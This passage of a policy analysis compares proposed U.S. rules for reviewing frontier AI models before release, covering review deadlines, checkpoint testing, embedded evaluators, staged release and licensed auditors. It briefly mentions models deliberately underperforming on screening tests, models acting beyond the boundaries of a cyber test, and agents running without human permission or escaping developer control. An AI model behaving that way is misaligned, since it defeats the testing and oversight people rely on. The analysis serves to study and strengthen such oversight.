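The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress abolished this kind of default approval, known as deemed approval, for new drugs in 1962.

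Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on day 0 and could otherwise launch it on day 20. The last row of the table concerns a later upgrade, which the developer submits on day 100, when it is ready for sale.

| Case | What happens | Earliest release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review | The NSA finishes on day 30 and recommends nothing | Day 30 | 10 days |
| Extended review | The NSA takes 60 days, and the developer needs 10 more to carry out its recommendations | Day 70 | 50 days |
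| Missed deadline, no extension | The NSA hasn't finished by day 30 | Day 30 | 10 days |
| Missed deadline after an extension | The NSA hasn't finished by day 60 | Day 60 | 40 days |
| Substantial modification | The NSA takes 30 days to review the upgrade and recommends nothing | Day 130 | 30 days, with the old version still on sale |

If the developer hands over a near-final model ten days earlier, the clean review causes no delay. This works only if the NSA accepts a version that may still change slightly before launch.

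In this example, the developer does better by ten days when the NSA misses the extended deadline than when it finishes on time with recommendations. The difference would be much larger if the NSA recommended something difficult. A developer that expects difficult recommendations therefore has a reason to hope the NSA misses the deadline.

The requirement to review substantial modifications could also lead to repeated reviews. If the changes that the NSA recommends count as a substantial modification, the developer has to submit the model again. Two extended reviews with ten days between them to make the changes would take 130 days, more than four times the basic 30-day window. The regulations could prevent this by letting the NSA check only the changes, with a deadline of perhaps a week.

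### How the other bills compare

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced in December 2024, would have allowed a longer window of 90 days to complete a review. Developers would first have tested their own models with an evaluation designed by a new review office in the Commerce Department, then sent in the results. An under secretary could then have opened a review. The office would have had an authorised budget of $50 million, five times what CAISI has now.

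The bill has no clause for a missed deadline. Read literally, it bans releasing a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it, so a developer that had tested its model and given notice could release it during the review. Commerce could have closed that gap through regulations on timing. Otherwise, a prohibition might have come after the developer had published the model's weights.

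A developer that did wait could have waited longer than 90 days. After the first review, the under secretary had five more days to announce a prohibition. The developer could then request a second review, which could take another 90 days plus five for the result, and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days to decide. The whole process could last 280 days, even if the developer filed each request immediately and every official met the deadline.

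The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's requirements, which include providing detailed information about training and design. The ban doesn't specify a number of days, so the wait would depend on how the Energy Department ran its testing programme. The bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day, which was the maximum under Romney's bill. However, Romney's bill also allowed prison sentences of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model.

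Senate leaders discussed another approach in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a draft that would legally require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

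Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed over who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

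| Proposal | Trigger | Days | Extension | If time runs out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 before partners get the model | None | The developer may go ahead | The developer, once the NSA director has decided that the order covers the model |
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial modification | 30 | One, of 30 days | The developer may go ahead | The NSA, through its recommendations |
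| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations, in a model that is general-purpose or built for a listed danger, and available in the US | 90 | None, but a second review and an appeal can take 90 days each | No rule; only a prohibition stops release | A Commerce under secretary, then the secretary on appeal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment of an advanced AI system | None in the deployment ban | None in the deployment ban | The developer waits until it complies | The Energy Department runs the tests |
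| Senate draft of September 2026 | The most capable models | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The government, with a challenge in federal court |

The table leaves out bills that rely mainly on audits, such as the one described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

How much a review can achieve in a fixed window depends partly on who conducts it. The NSA has the clearances and hacking expertise for a cyber review, but biology is further from its usual work. Romney's bill required the new office to have experts in biotechnology and physics as well as AI and cybersecurity. Bill text published in July by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an AI Risk Board. Several officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would choose its members. Such a board could draw on more kinds of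 expertise, but several agencies might struggle to agree within 30 days.

### Deemed approval in hard cases

Suppose a full review takes 400 working days of staff time and the NSA assigns ten people to it. A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, so they would finish about half the review. Extending the window to 60 days would give them just enough time to finish, so developers would routinely face an extension meant for unusual cases. With only five people, about half the review would be done when the model went on sale on day 60. Congress could therefore weaken the law considerably by underfunding the NSA, without amending the law itself.

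If a missed deadline counted as refusal, a shortage of reviewers would keep models off the market. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby Congress for more reviewers, as drug companies had when they agreed to pay fees. Under deemed approval, where a missed deadline counts as approval, that lobbying falls mostly to people worried about safety, who usually have less money.

A developer can also use up the review period by delaying full access. It might give the NSA a model with its filters on and take until day 25 to supply the version without them. The NSA would then have five days left for the most important tests, or 35 with the extension. Starting the review period only when access is complete would remove this incentive, but officials could then delay the start by repeatedly finding something else missing, as the FDA did with thalidomide. Romney's bill had a similar weakness,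 because its 90 days began when the under secretary accepted the developer's notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it.

A published list of what developers must provide would help with both problems. The NSA could have five working days to identify any listed items that are missing, after which the clock would run. The NSA could stop the clock later only if the developer withdrew access or failed to provide a listed item. Some gaps would be nobody's fault. For example, METR couldn't run one of OpenAI's tools on its main tests for technical reasons. The developer should still bear the delay, because it is usually better placed to solve the problem.

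What if testers find a warning sign on day 29? The NSA can extend the review, and a little arithmetic shows why it should. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and testers see the warning sign in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule:

chance that the model is dangerous = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

If there is no warning sign, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1%. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and another 30 days of testing would halve that chance. The extension would then prevent about $3 billion of expected harm if there is a warning sign, and about $120 million if there isn't. At the invented cost of $50 million a day used earlier, the extension costs $1.5 billion, so it is worthwhile only when testers have found a warning sign. Requiring the NSA to give a specific reason for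 each extension would therefore prevent most of the wasteful ones.

A warning sign on day 59 is harder to handle because the NSA has no extension left. It could recommend that the developer hold the model until the problem is resolved, and the developer would generally have to comply. This exception means the deadline constrains a reviewer who is slow much more than one who is worried about the model. The FDA's clinical holds work similarly. An anxious official might recommend a hold just to avoid running out of time. The same pressure could lead a less anxious official to clear a doubtful model too quickly, as seems to have happened with some drugs.

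If five developers submit models in the same month, the NSA must decide how to divide its staff. A single team that needs 30 days for each model could complete two by day 60, and the other three would go on sale unreviewed. If the team instead split its time evenly, every model would get 40% of a full review. Reviewing the most capable models first is probably best, since an ordinary model is less likely to pose a new danger. But developers that had complied with costly recommendations would then see competitors launch without receiving any, and might time their own submissions for busy periods.

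If a developer updates its model every two weeks and every update counts as a substantial change, the NSA will have about two reviews of that model open at any time. If small changes never count, they can add up to a large one. Eight updates that each improve some dangerous ability by 3% would improve it by 27% in total, though none would exceed a 10% threshold. The regulations should therefore compare each update with the last version the NSA reviewed, rather than the last version released. They should also count weakening a filter as a substantial change, because it can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

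### Release by default or refusal by default

The best argument for release by default is that it limits what the government can do by delaying. Officials who dislike a company can't keep its model off the market by never finishing the review. They have to state an objection that others can examine. The treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this a serious consideration. Release by default also limits the strategic harm from delay, which an open-ended review does not. If a quarter of Chinese progress depends on American releases, a 60-day delay would shorten a 210-day release gap to 165 days, while the capability gap would grow by about 15 days.

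There is also a strong argument for refusal by default. Reviewers are most likely to run out of time on a model that their existing tests can't measure, so deemed approval would release the models officials know least about. The developer also controls much of what the reviewer needs, so it seems reasonable for the developer to bear the consequences if the review isn't finished.

Whether a model is approved or refused by default when the review window ends should probably depend on how easily the developer can undo the release. A model on the developer's own servers can go on sale by default if testers have found no warning sign, because the developer can still withdraw it. Refusal by default makes more sense for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. But this rule would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, so it should apply only to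 models above a high danger threshold.

The law could also allow an option between release and refusal. When the review window ends, the developer could sell the model to vetted customers for another 30 days while the review continues. Defenders would get the model and the developer would earn some revenue, but fewer attackers would have access. This would work poorly for a consumer product, but it is close to what OpenAI did with Sol.

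A judge could also decide whether a hold can continue past the deadline. The Senate negotiators wanted companies to be able to challenge a block in court, which would put the burden of suing on the developer. The typical leading model is ahead for only about seven weeks, so a developer could win its case and still lose most of that time. Merger law puts the burden of suing on the government. A similar rule for AI could let officials ask for an emergency order before day 60, based on evidence the judge can see in private. They would have to document a danger, and an unfinished review would not be enough.

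## Ways to test without holding up release

A review window limits how long a developer waits, but testing still happens after the model is finished and before it launches. Testers can shorten the wait by starting earlier, testing some models less, or letting some customers use a model while testing continues. Congress could also have outsiders review the developer's safety process instead of each model, which needn't delay any launch.

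### Testing before the model is final

During training, a developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. Testers can do most of their work on a late checkpoint and repeat only the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI has tried something like this with its o3 model. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

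Suppose a full test programme takes 60 days. If it starts when the final model is ready, the release is 60 days late. If testers do 45 of those days on checkpoints and have to repeat five, 20 days remain:

delay = 60 − 45 + 5 = 20 days

These figures are illustrative. They assume that the developer could otherwise launch on day 0, when the final model is ready.

| Work | Start with the final model | Start with checkpoints |
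|---|---|---|
| Tests that can use a checkpoint | Days 0 to 45 | Days −45 to 0 |
| Repeats on the final model | None | Days 0 to 5 |
| Tests that need the final model, such as attacks on its safeguards | Days 45 to 60 | Days 5 to 20 |
| Release | Day 60 | Day 20 |

If the developer's other preparations would last until day 15 anyway, testing adds only five days.

The main risk of testing an early checkpoint is that later training changes the model so much that the results no longer apply. Testers can check for this by giving the checkpoint and the final model the same tasks. With 500 tasks and a success rate of about 40%, two versions tested on different tasks could differ by six percentage points by chance. If both versions attempt the same tasks and get the same result on 90% of them, a difference of about three points is enough to suggest a real change.

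If the repeats reveal a large change, testers have to redo the other 40 days of work and the release moves back to day 60. If that happens one time in five, the average delay is 28 days, less than half the original 60. Starting early therefore rarely delays the release, though it can waste a good deal of labour.

Repeated tests can detect only changes in what they measure. A model that learned to attack networks in its last week of training could get the same score as before on a biology test, so testers need to repeat at least one demanding test for each danger. A developer could also save its most powerful training for after the checkpoint tests. A rule could discourage this by requiring a full retest if more than a set share of the training took place after those tests.

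### Evaluators inside the company

Early testing is easier when evaluators already work on site. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would also get employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The staff can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level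 access* describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though it is OpenAI's largest of its kind, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

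Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that the industry had no standards yet for embedded assessment, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, but it has so far offered much less than Altman promised.

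An embedded team could make the 45 early days in the schedule practical, because it could test each checkpoint as it appeared. So far there is little sign that anyone has used an embedded team this way. OpenAI's four projects deal with alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is a release test for cyberattacks or weapons. METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

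Working closely with a company may also make evaluators less independent. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Accenture's position is more awkward. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

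Some evidence suggests that a close relationship between a developer and a tester can survive criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

Secrecy may be harder to solve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. A government reviewer who could read the full version would need to rely on it much less.

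### Matching the test to the change

Not every release needs 20 days of testing. A short screening test, such as a set of difficult hacking tasks, could identify the models that need the full programme. Executive Order 14409 already uses a cyber benchmark to decide which models its framework covers.

Suppose developers release 100 models, five of them dangerous. A three-day screen flags four of the five, along with about ten safe ones. If flagged models get 20 more days of full testing, they wait 23 days and the rest wait three. The average wait is just under six days instead of 20, but one dangerous model is released after only three days of testing. These figures are also invented, and the miss rate would be higher if models deliberately did badly on the screen. Requiring full tests after any large increase in training computation would help, because a model can't hide how much its developer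 used.

Minor updates could get an even shorter check that covers only what has changed. If a developer makes six updates a year and each needs a two-day check, the total wait is 12 days, compared with 120 under the 20-day programme. Deciding what counts as minor is difficult. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Retraining that made a model much better at hacking might not fit that definition if customers used the model as before, unless officials treated the result as a new model. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which could close this gap.

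### Partners first, or everyone with conditions

Staged release lets testing continue after the first customers have the model. In the illustrative schedule, vetted partners could start on day 5, once testers had finished the repeats. They would get the model 15 days sooner than without staging, but the public would still wait until day 20. OpenAI and Anthropic both used staged releases in 2026.

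More partners mean more chances of a leak. If each partner independently has a probability q of leaking or misusing the model, then with n partners:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 partners and about 39% with 100. Keeping the model on the developer's servers limits the damage, because a careless partner can then leak a password or some outputs but not the weights.

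Testing by experts still carries risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the boundaries of a cyber test. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards, so testing partners may handle a more dangerous version than ordinary customers do. They therefore need better containment than a bank trying out a coding assistant.

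A bolder version would also give the public access on day 5, with conditions. The developer might have to keep the model on its own servers, block most cyber and biology requests until testing ended, and withdraw the model if testers found a specified danger. Everyone would get the model 15 days earlier. If one release in 20 turned out to be dangerous, and testers typically found the problem halfway through those 15 days, the public would have access to each dangerous model for about a week.

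Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how well the temporary restrictions work. Conditional release doesn't work for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them. Developers may also resist withdrawing a model once customers depend on it, so the law would need to define in advance what triggers a withdrawal. After the government's order against Fable 5, the Institute for Law & AI argued that federal legislation on such risks was urgent, whether or not the order was wise.

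### Preparation, staff and automation

A lot of testing time goes into getting a new model to work with the tester's equipment. In November 2025, METR was unable to run OpenAI's Codex software on its main tasks. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR a setup guide for that software and updated answers to a questionnaire OpenAI had completed for an earlier report. If standing access like this cut setup from five days to one, it would save four days on every model and reduce protection very little.

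Prepared tests go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out, for example, that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testers should keep some tests private so developers can't train models to pass them. A permanent connection to unreleased models is also an attractive target for spies.

More reviewers would shorten queues. The June House draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That would raise its annual budget tenfold. But CAISI would still need time to find people who can test a model for help with biological weapons, and it would compete with AI companies to hire them.

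AI agents can do more of the reading, but not yet very reliably. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

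People can check a sample of the transcripts that the software clears. In the earlier example, reading all 3,000 transcripts took 1,000 hours. If software flags 150 and staff read those plus 300 of the others chosen at random, the work takes 150 hours, or about a week for four people. If all 300 are clean, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a problem. That could still leave up to 28 problem transcripts, which is tolerable for minor misbehaviour but not for behaviour that could cause serious harm if it happened once.

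### Licensing the auditor

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer, would keep outside review entirely separate from the release schedule. The Commerce Department would license auditors, called independent verification organizations, and every very large developer would have to hire one. In the July text, that means a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

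The auditor would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. By the time it launched a new model, the developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval, so outside review wouldn't delay a routine release.

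To get a licence, an auditor would have to submit its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That risk would give auditors a reason to examine models, not just paperwork. It matters because the bill would protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But developers would choose their own auditors, and an auditor with few possible clients might be reluctant to upset any of them.

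The industry group NetChoice objected to what it called the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, saying it could expose companies' trade secrets, according to Roll Call.

The bigger weakness is that periodic review could miss problems in a new model. Suppose an auditor files its report on day 0 and the developer launches a much more capable model on day 10. The next regular report might not arrive until about day 180. The auditor would have to file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, but the launch itself would not start that deadline, and the bill does not require the auditor to test the model before launch. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, but officials would have to know there was a reason to.

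A developer might also follow its framework perfectly and still miss a new ability because its tests are too easy for its latest model. A good auditor might notice this, much as METR criticised Anthropic's survey, but couldn't tell what the model would do on harder tests without running them.

As a fallback, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model as soon as a preliminary look suggested an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk. If Congress had passed the bill before June, the administration could not lawfully have used export controls against Fable 5 for that reason.

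### A judge's order before any halt

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and review developers regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

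| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need outside review | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Under Anthropic's June framework, those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Evaluator finds an imminent danger | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours | Tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
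| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court gets involved | Generally after a final order | Before any suspension |

Anthropic's thresholds would cover more companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but still considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

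The court requirement protects developers from arbitrary officials, a protection Anthropic has good reason to want after June, but it takes time. Suppose an evaluator identifies a danger on day 0 and reports it on day 3, the department files its case on day 10, and the judge rules on day 24. The model could stay on sale for all 24 days unless the developer withdrew it or the judge granted a temporary order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend it on day 3.

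The department would also have trouble proving that a model meets the draft's threshold. The risk must be imminent, must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An outside evaluator might not have tested the model at all by launch day, so the department would have to rely mainly on the developer's own results.

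Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the registered evaluator to run a short check of each major new model before launch. If the evaluator already had access, five days might be enough to repeat the key tests, and the developer could continue its other preparations in the meantime. The model still wouldn't need government approval to go on sale, but the evaluator would have some current evidence if the department had to go to court.

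### Risks before any release

These changes to a release schedule do little if a model causes harm while only its developer is using it, as happened with Hugging Face. Regular reviews of the whole company are better suited to this danger. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside several companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically instead of being timed to public releases.

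The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. Its audits would cover internal use, and large developers would normally send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use every three months. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

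Checkpoint testing can also help here. In the illustrative schedule, testers start 45 days before the model is final, when staff may already be using early versions, so they could find a danger weeks sooner than by waiting for the finished model. This causes little delay as long as staff can keep using the model while the tests run. If they have to stop until the results arrive, the release may still be on time, but development of the next model slows down.
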